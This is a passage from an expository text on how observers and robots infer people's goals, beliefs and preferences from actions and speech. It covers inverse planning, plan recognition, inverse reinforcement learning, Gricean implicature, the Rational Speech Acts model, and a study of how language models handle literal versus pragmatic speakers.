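The aliens could see the whole maze, whereas people often act on incomplete or false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended inverse planning to such cases in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In one of their animations, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears, so an observer that considers only visible objects could not infer that he wanted it.

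The model follows the student's reasoning in three steps: he sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and then plans a route based on those beliefs. Bayes' rule runs these steps in reverse:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

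Percepts are what the agent sees. The first term on the right is the same β formula as before, except that the agent plans using its beliefs about the world. The other terms describe how the agent updates its beliefs, what it can see, and what the observer assumed at the start.

Ana's kitchen also shows why the robot has to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose the kettle works, but there is a 10% chance that Ana believes it is broken. If she does, she will use the pot whatever her goal. The probability that she uses the pot when she wants tea then rises from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, and the posterior probability that she wants tea rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Seeing her use the pot also raises the probability that she thinks the kettle is broken from 0.10 to 0.27. If the robot then sees a tea bag in her hand and learns that she does want tea, that probability rises to about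 0.7, because she would rarely use the pot for tea if she thought the kettle worked.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 78 animations. The analysis excluded five of these because no rational agent would have behaved that way. In a second experiment, participants knew which of three food carts someone preferred and had to infer the carts' locations from how he searched. The table compares the full model with two reduced versions and with a model based on motion cues.

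| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting judgements about desires, as expected if people infer beliefs and desires together. The motion-cue model was almost as good as the full model on beliefs, but the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers for the first experiment and 48 for the second. The full model used the same principles in both. Its 0.91 for desires is a little less impressive than it looks, because it came from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, its predictions had almost no relation to people's judgements.

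### Using an ordinary planner

The maze models compute the best action from every square for every goal. This is feasible on a small grid, but thirty kitchen objects that can each be in or out of a cupboard have over a billion arrangements. Planning programs avoid listing them all. A classical planner takes a starting situation, a goal, and a description of what each action requires, what it changes and how much effort it takes. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with little total effort. Such planners existed long before anyone used them to recognise goals.

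Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, showed how to infer a goal from actions without the library of plans that Kautz's logical recogniser needed. Their method keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the right order. In their example, someone rearranges a stack of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. After the observer sees three particular moves, the shortest plans that include them still take 14 moves for "tray" but more for the other two words, so "tray" is the only goal left.

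This rule is as brittle as Kautz's, because one wasted move can eliminate the true goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with probabilities. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The method then uses the difference:

Δ = (cost with the observed actions) − (cost without them)

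P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If Ana wants tea, Δ for the pot is 3, and at β = 1 the likelihood is again about 0.05. With only two options, the formula is the same as before.

The planner needs no changes. The observer adds a marker to the description of the kitchen that becomes true only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order. For each possible goal, the observer then asks the planner for one plan that reaches the goal with the marker true and another that reaches it with the marker false, so ten goals require solving twenty planning problems. The method still works if the observer misses some of the actions, because the planner fills the gaps.

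It isn't enough to compare the cost of the observed behaviour with the cost of the best plan overall, as an example from Ramírez and Geffner shows. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes a step up, and its three possible destinations are above it to the left, straight ahead and to the right. A step up is part of a shortest route to all three, so it doesn't lengthen the journey to any of them. But only an agent going straight ahead would have lost time by not stepping up first. The step is therefore better evidence for that destination, and Δ reflects this.

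The formula is approximate because it uses only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed action, the action should have a probability of about a quarter, but the formula gives it a half.

One of the six test domains was a kitchen, where the program had to infer from the objects someone took and the appliances they used whether they were making breakfast, lunch or dinner. The true meal ranked first or tied for first in 88% of cases when the program was given a tenth of these actions, and in 100% when it was given half. But the program often could not narrow the list to one meal. Even when it was given every action, an average of nearly 1.5 meals tied for first.

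In the kitchen tests, a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds was almost as accurate as one that guarantees an optimal plan, and it took about a second instead of minutes. It was much worse at recognising words from blocks. With half the actions visible, the true word was among its top candidates in only 54% of cases, compared with 100% for the slower planner. Poor plans give misleading estimates of the effort each goal requires, so the time saved isn't always worth it. All these tests used computer-generated behaviour, and the true goal was always on the list of possible goals.

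Planner-based recognition has since become a standard approach. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extended it to actions with uncertain results and agents that can't see everything. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses their 2009 definition of the task.

### Agents that plan badly

In the β formula, the agent knows the best plan and sometimes fails to follow it. People more often fail to find the best plan. They look a few steps ahead, start on something promising and think again when they get stuck. This difference affects what an observer can infer from a mistake. If Ana takes the pot by accident, she will probably correct it with her next action, but if she has overlooked something, she will take several more steps that make sense given her incomplete plan.

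Outright failures are even harder for the earlier methods to handle. Suppose someone uses their only key on the door closest to a gem, then finds a second locked door behind it. No plan can now reach the gem, so a planner reports that the goal is impossible, although anyone watching could see that the person was trying to get the gem.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), therefore model the planning itself. Their simulated agent has a limited search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops thinking. It draws this number at random, with middling values the most common. While searching, it tends to explore situations with a low total of cost so far plus estimated distance to the goal:

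P(explore situation s) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated remaining cost) / γ)

The parameter γ controls how random the search is. The formula has the same exponential form as the β formula, but it governs what the agent thinks about instead of what it does. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan towards the last situation it explored. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

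The observer can't calculate the probability of every plan such an agent might make, so it works with a sample of guesses. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. Draw a set of guesses, each with a goal from the candidate list and, at first, no plan.
2. After each new observation, check whether each guess already includes a plan for the next step. If not, run the limited planner to extend it.
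3. Compare what each guess predicted with what the agent did, and increase or reduce the weight of the guess accordingly.
4. If a few guesses have most of the weight, drop the weakest and copy the strongest. Then propose changes to some of them, such as a different goal or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its posterior.

The algorithm extends plans only when needed, so it avoids solving the whole problem for every goal in advance. The fourth step also lets it return to a goal it dropped too soon.

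Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Boltzmann-rational inference in a maze of doors, keys and coloured gems. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem collects one key, sets off, then turns back for a second key it needs. SIPS at first rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal, but switches to blue when the agent turns back. The Boltzmann method still rates yellow higher, because random errors in action can easily explain the backtracking. Over ten such paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because this was a pilot study with only eight people.

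Results on the wider tests were more mixed. The standard Boltzmann method usually couldn't finish its calculations on large problems, and in the maze it did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore also tested it with an unfair advantage, supplying in advance the situations the agent would pass through. A quarter of the way along the maze paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the advantaged method. Three-quarters of the way along, SIPS was still at 74%, while the advantaged method had reached 80%. In a computer-security problem with twenty possible goals, the advantaged method was more accurate throughout. SIPS is mainly faster and better at handling mistakes, but it isn't more accurate on every kind of behaviour.

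In those tests, the inefficient behaviour came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes. The researchers also tested SIPS on paths from five people, and it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with lettered blocks. Its accuracy in the maze fell to 53% for simulated agents that gave up searching much sooner than SIPS assumes, and no algorithm can learn much from behaviour that is close to random.

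Researchers have since added other human limitations to inverse planning. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cites work that infers what an agent tends to overlook. SIPS needs a finite list of goals, though a later, open-ended version can generate new ones.

### From goals to reward functions

A goal such as tea is either achieved or not. Ana may also have preferences about how she achieves it, such as not waiting long or not doing extra washing up. A reward function can represent both the goal and these preferences by giving every outcome a number. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or its policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The name comes from reinforcement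 learning, in which a program is given a reward function and learns how to act.

Inferring a goal is a special case of inferring a reward function, in which the reward is 1 when the agent achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. The general method also plans for each candidate and compares the plan with what the agent did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumed that the agent behaves optimally, and described all the reward functions that would make its behaviour optimal. There are usually infinitely many, so an observer needs another reason to choose among them. One of Ng and Russell's answers was to prefer the function under which the observed policy beats the second-best by the widest margin.

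Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used a prior instead, and calculated a probability distribution over reward functions. The likelihood has the same form as before, with expected reward in place of cost:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the current situation, R is a candidate reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as it can.

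Suppose the robot already knows that Ana is making pasta and wants to know how much she minds waiting. Heating the water in the kettle first saves four minutes but leaves one more thing to clean. Let w be the cost to Ana of a minute's wait, where cleaning one item costs 1. Starting with the pot then costs her 4w − 1 more than starting with the kettle, and at β = 1:

P(pot | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(4w − 1))

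If w is below 0.25, the pot is the better choice for her. The robot starts by assuming that all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the probability that w is below 0.25 is 0.25. This probability rises to 0.49 after she chooses the pot once, and to 0.78 after she chooses it three times. The robot can use what it has learned when she makes soup, or when it decides whether to wait for a quiet moment to run the dishwasher.

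There is no longer a list to go through, because w can take any value in a range. The prior becomes a density, which gives probabilities to ranges of values instead of single ones, and the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral:

p(R | D) = P(D | R) p(R) / ∫ P(D | R′) p(R′) dR′

where D is the observed behaviour. It makes no sense to ask how probable it is that w is exactly 0.2, but the robot can ask how probable it is that Ana would prefer the pot.

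A computer can evaluate the integral by trying closely spaced values if there is only one unknown number. With twenty unknowns, trying just ten values of each would mean planning from scratch for 10²⁰ combinations, so observers have to rely on samples or approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods used on real-world problems avoid the difficulty by returning a single best estimate. A single estimate hides how many other reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. With a full posterior, a robot can choose actions that work reasonably well under all the likely reward functions, or collect more evidence where its uncertainty matters most.

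In a related method, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assign probabilities to whole sequences of decisions instead of individual actions. When actions have predictable results, two routes with the same total reward are then equally likely, even if one passes many more junctions where the agent could have turned off. This suits behaviour such as driving, where people regularly take routes that are good but not the best.

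β also causes a new problem. If the observer doubles every reward and halves β, the predicted behaviour is exactly the same, so behaviour alone can't show whether Ana cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully. Researchers usually fix β or the scale of the rewards before they start.

A continuous range of reward functions contains infinitely many candidates, but the designer still decides what they can depend on. If they depend only on waiting and washing-up, no value of w can represent a wish for sterile jars.

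## From words to goals: implicature

Ana could save the robot a lot of calculation by telling it that she is sterilising jam jars. But people rarely state a goal in full, because they expect listeners to fill in what they leave out. If Ana says "Could you get the tongs?", she doesn't mention the jars, and she literally asks only whether the robot is able to get the tongs, but she expects it to bring them. Linguists and philosophers use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words and expects the hearer to work out.

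### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term and developed the first theory of how implicature works. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he starts from the idea that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, even if it is a vague one. His cooperative principle asks each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that moment. Four groups of maxims fill in the details:

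- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice's maxims are most useful to listeners, though they read like advice to speakers. A listener can assume that speakers roughly follow them, just as an observer who infers goals from actions assumes that the agent is roughly rational.

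The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of Grice's examples, in which a driver says "I'm low on gas" and another person replies "There is a station around the corner on Main St." He doesn't say whether the station is open, but the driver will assume it is. Her reasoning follows a general pattern that Grice described. She has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating, and he could be cooperating only if he thought the station might be open, since a closed one would be irrelevant. He knows she can work this out and has done nothing to stop her, so he means her to think she can buy gas there, or is at least willing to let her think so. He had to interpret her remark too, because she never said she wanted to buy any.

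Maxims can conflict. Suppose the robot asks Ana when she will need the stove again and she answers "later". This gives less information than the robot asked for, but a precise time might have been a guess. If the robot assumes that she is cooperating, it can infer that she doesn't know exactly when.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. The man could have added "but it may be closed", whereas "but there isn't a station there" would have contradicted what he had already said. In the encyclopedia's example, saying that something looks red suggests some doubt about its colour, unless the speaker adds that she doesn't mean to suggest any. An observer should therefore store the literal content of an utterance separately from what it has inferred, so that it can drop the inference and keep the rest. If Ana says "I'll need the big pot" and then "but not yet", the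 robot should stop fetching the pot but remember that she will want it.

Davies (2000) argues that readers tend to mistake Grice's technical term "cooperation" for everyday helpfulness, and that cooperation is peripheral to his thought, which centers on the rationality of human action. Two people having a row can still follow the maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-Griceans later modified Grice's principles to some extent, while relevance theorists replaced them with a principle of communicative efficiency. To use any of these theories, a robot also needs a way to calculate which interpretation is most likely.

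### Requests that don't look like requests

Suppose the kitchen window is open and Ana says "It's cold in here". She knows the robot has a thermometer, so she has little reason to report the temperature for its own sake. The robot can consider which goal would have made her say this, just as it considered which goal would have made her reach for the pot. The example below applies Bayes' rule as before, with invented numbers.

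| What Ana wants | Prior | Likelihood of the remark | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window closed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.54 |
| The heating on | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.27 |
| Only to chat | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.19 |

The remark is equally likely whether Ana wants heating or wants the window closed. Closing the window is the more likely goal only because the window is open, which made that goal twice as probable before she spoke. If Ana were standing beside the window with her hands free, she could have closed it herself, so the remark would be weaker evidence that she wants the robot to close it. If she adds "but leave the window open", the robot can rule out that goal, and heating becomes the most likely one at 0.59.

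Some indirect requests are so common that people hardly notice them. *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, by Smith, Goodman and Frank, gives the example of "can you close the window?", from which a listener infers that the speaker wants it closed now because she is cold. The question works as a request partly because people can only do what they are able to do. The listener also considers what the speaker already knows. Someone who asks a dinner guest "Can you pass the salt?" can see that the guest is able to, so the literal question would be pointless. A physiotherapist might ask a patient the same question to find out the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether the dinner guest has heard a request or only a question that functions as one, but the guest has to make the same inference in both cases.

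The inferred goal can go well beyond the words. A customer asks a shop assistant "Where are the steaks?" and the assistant replies "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them, though the customer may have planned to pick them up without help. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied similar remarks made to language models. For example, someone who types "I don't know how to start this assignment" is usually asking for guidance. In the study, 67.6% of participants preferred replies to prompts that took the implied meaning into account over replies to literal prompts.

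### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's maxims don't specify what to do when they conflict or how confident the listener should be. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, point out that people can resolve these conflicts and judge how confident to be, so speakers of a language must share some way of weighing one maxim against another. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses one such method mathematically. It treats speaking as an action and applies inverse planning to the speaker's choice of words.

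The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* explains the model using a game with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The listener has to guess the object.

The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every object that the word doesn't describe and has no other way to choose among the rest:

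L₀(object | word) ∝ [1 if the word is true of the object, otherwise 0] × P(object)

If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, this listener gives the following probabilities.

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The speaker wants this listener to choose the right object and prefers words that take little effort:

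S₁(word | object) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(object | word) − cost(word)])

This formula has the same form as the one for actions, with α in place of β. When α is 1 and all the words are equally easy to say, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" would succeed every time and "blue" half the time, so the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

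| Object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Finally, the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(object | word) ∝ S₁(word | object) × P(object)

The speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. The listener favors the square because the speaker didn't say "circle", which she probably would have said if she had meant the circle.

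The inference is stronger if the speaker chooses her words more carefully. At α = 4, the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.89. The inference is weaker if the better word is harder to say. If the penalty for saying "circle" is about 0.7 higher than for the other words, the speaker says "blue" half the time for either blue object, and the listener can no longer tell them apart. If the listener thinks the speaker is twice as likely to be talking about the circle as about either square, the original preference reverses, and the circle's probability is 0.57. In a web-based version of the game, the model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with people's judgements.

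The same calculation explains why "some" usually conveys "not all". In an example from Bergen and colleagues, a speaker who has seen a class's test results can say either "some of the students passed" or "all of the students passed". Suppose it is equally likely that all passed and that only some did. If all passed, "some" is true but less informative, so at α = 1 the speaker uses it only a third of the time. If only some passed, "some" is the only true option. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener assigns "not all" a probability of 0.75. This assumes that the speaker has seen all the results. A teacher halfway through marking might say "some" because she doesn't yet know about the rest.

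The basic model can't explain every implicature. "Lee got the car to stop" suggests that Lee didn't simply use the brakes, because otherwise the speaker would have said "Lee stopped the car". But if the two sentences have the same literal meaning, nothing in the model connects the longer one with unusual methods. Bergen and colleagues could derive this kind of inference only by letting the speaker and listener be uncertain about what the words literally mean.

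It is also unclear where the reasoning should stop, because a speaker could reason about the pragmatic listener, the listener could reason about that speaker, and so on without end. Smith and colleagues note that a few levels are enough to model how people behave in such games.

In the game with the coloured shapes, the listener already knows that the speaker's goal is to identify an object. In ordinary conversation, the goal is often what the listener most needs to know. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* describes extensions in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals. These can account for hyperbole, irony and metaphor. If Ana complains that she has a million jars to fill, a listener who thinks she wants to report a number will find this absurd, but one who considers that she may want to express her feelings can infer that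 she has a lot of jars and is tired of them.

### Combining words with actions

When Ana asks for the tongs, the robot has already seen her put the large pot on the stove, so it starts with probabilities of 0.08 for tea, 0.61 for pasta and 0.31 for soup. Suppose the request has a likelihood of 0.001 if she is making tea, 0.1 if she is making pasta and 0.02 if she is making soup. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood and rescaling raises the probability of pasta to 0.91. But she wants the tongs to lift hot jars out of the water, so her request has made the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

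Actions can also show what an ambiguous request refers to. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) describes a woman who is tidying a room and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" There are several things on the sofa, but she has been putting books into a box, so she probably wants a book. The paper's system first infers what the person wants the robot to do, then plans how to do it. It completed 64.5% of tasks in HandMeThat, a test set of ambiguous household requests, and did better than versions that went straight from words to actions.

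Multiplying the likelihoods as in the tongs example treats Ana's words and actions as independent evidence once her goal is fixed. But both depend on how she plans to reach the goal and on what she expects the robot to do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CLIPS that models her planning. It assumes that the person works out a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and expects the assistant to carry out the rest. This avoids an endless chain in which each reasons about what the other is thinking.

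The joint plan follows the familiar formula, but each option is now a pair of actions:

P(person's action, assistant's action | plan) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal)

CLIPS then models how the person might turn part of the plan into an instruction. It simulates the next steps of the plan, keeps the important actions, such as handing over a key, and selects a few of them at random to form a command. A language model estimates how likely someone would be to express that command in the words the person actually used. Several commands could lead to the same sentence, so CLIPS adds them up:

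P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The language model therefore doesn't guess the goal. It provides one likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines that with the likelihood of the person's actions:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The assistant then adds up the probabilities of all the plans for each goal. The speaker here, unlike the one in the Rational Speech Acts model, doesn't consider how the listener would interpret other words she could have used. But her instructions come from a plan, so the assistant can work out what she left out.

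The assistant has to ignore its own past actions in this calculation, because it chose them itself and they aren't evidence of what the person wants. If it counted them, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that standing still was its part of the joint plan, and that the person's goal must therefore need no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze of doors, keys and coloured gems, and on 25 in a simulated household. In one maze problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and only her route shows which one she means. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, so a helpful assistant should bring both. In a household problem, she puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. 100 people each judged 15 of the maze problems. The table shows the average probability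 each method assigned to the true goal, and how closely its judgements in the maze correlated with people's.

| Method | True goal, maze | True goal, household | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested | – |

Guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions were of little use on their own, but they helped a good deal when combined with the words. No method could have reached 1, because some problems don't contain enough information to identify the goal. In the maze, plans based on the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps to reach the goal as plans based on CLIPS.

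These results are from 2024, when GPT-4V was a leading model that could read images, so they don't show how current models would compare. The researchers also designed the problems to include the kinds of ambiguity that CLIPS can resolve. CLIPS also checks every goal on its list, which becomes impractical when there are many possible goals, plans and commands.

### Actions that are meant to inform

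People also choose actions for what an observer will learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to do it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat too long. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is simply trying to get coffee, so it may misread these extra steps.

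Their main example shows when it is worth giving up some reward to teach. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She first makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is maximising only her immediate reward will conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between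 about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator who only wanted reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited other good places, and the robot made better choices later. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate randomness in the demonstrator's actions. With β at 0, the robot learned nothing, as before. If it assumed she acted perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same path, so she couldn't show the robot which one was hers.

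These demonstrations came from an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret them. In practice, the robot may not know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for the robot to assume someone is teaching when she isn't, or to miss that she is. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic.

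In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, by the same reasoning as with the coloured shapes. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden. If the person was literal, she may have taken the pavement for no particular reason, so the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. If she was pedagogic, the literal robot has only learned less than it could have.

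Milli and Dragan proved that this difference holds in every game in which the person and robot share the same payoff:

pedagogic person, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. First, a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Third, a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one can never do better than a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one, and it can do much worse.

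They then tested this on demonstrations by 60 people from an experiment in Mark Ho and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could either be safe or lose the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants simply played. The others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn the learner's points as a bonus. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours, and sometimes walked in circles over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

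As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were simply playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were teaching, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people who had been told about the learner. In simulations with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But that was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

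Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict actions better but identify the goals behind them less well. It may predict very accurately what people usually do under each goal, yet be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another. Their evidence comes from one grid game, but it supports the cautious default that a robot unsure whether Ana is teaching it should treat her actions as if she isn't.

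### Learning how a particular person speaks

With repeated contact, an observer can learn how much each person expects others to infer, instead of relying on a default. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a block-building game. A builder might read "Stack three green blocks" and then "Build a yellow stack to the right", with no height given for the yellow stack. People normally assume that it should match the stack they have just built. This assumption was always correct with one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but with the other, Literal Lisa, it was correct for only four of the twelve incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gave eight complete instructions, all of them reliable.

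A builder using Bayes' rule could quickly learn whether a speaker is like Lisa or like Pia. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that the speaker is like Lisa, whose incomplete instructions mislead it two-thirds of the time, and allows for a 5% chance of misunderstanding someone like Pia. After one misunderstanding, the probability that the speaker is like Lisa rises to 0.77. The builder should then stop trusting its inferences about what she leaves out, but keep trusting what she says.

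The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three were equally confident with both speakers when the instructions were complete. When the instructions were incomplete, their average confidence was lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People showed a larger difference than any of the models. Gemini also remained distrustful when it moved on from Lisa to Pia, which was unusual among people.

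In the second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and asking a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly earned 5 points. A guess with probability p of being right earned 20p − 10 points on average, so guessing was better only if p was above 0.75. A builder that had worked out the difference between the speakers should have asked about all of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's.

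| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT's confidence ratings had reflected the difference between the speakers most clearly, yet it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction. In the human version of the game, half the participants asked at least one question, although they never received answers. They asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The models commented that Pia was easier to follow, but attributed this to Lisa leaving things out more often, when both speakers did so equally often.

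### Speakers who don't cooperate

Lisa was careless, but she wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The researchers made sure some of her incomplete instructions fitted the usual assumption, so that she wouldn't seem deliberately unhelpful. Other speakers have reasons to hide what they want, such as keeping a surprise secret or getting a better price.

A speaker who obviously breaches a maxim may still be cooperating. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who is applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only his good English and regular attendance. The teacher must know that the reader needs more, and could have refused to write at all. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is bad at philosophy and would rather not write it down. The teacher conveys this implicature by breaching the maxim in a way the reader is meant to notice.

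A hidden breach is more dangerous because the usual reasoning misleads the listener. Suppose the speaker in the game with the coloured shapes never says anything false but wants the listener to remain uncertain. If her object is the blue circle, she will always say "blue", since "circle" would identify it. If it is the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally vague, so she says each half the time. On hearing "blue", a listener who assumes she is cooperative will still give the blue square a probability of 0.6.

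The listener can protect itself by allowing for the possibility that she is evasive. If the probability of this is q, she says "blue" for the circle with probability (1 − q)/3 + q, and for the square with probability 1/2 as before. The two are equal when q is 0.25, so "blue" no longer favours the square at that point, and it favours the circle if q is higher. The word still rules out the green square, because she hasn't lied.

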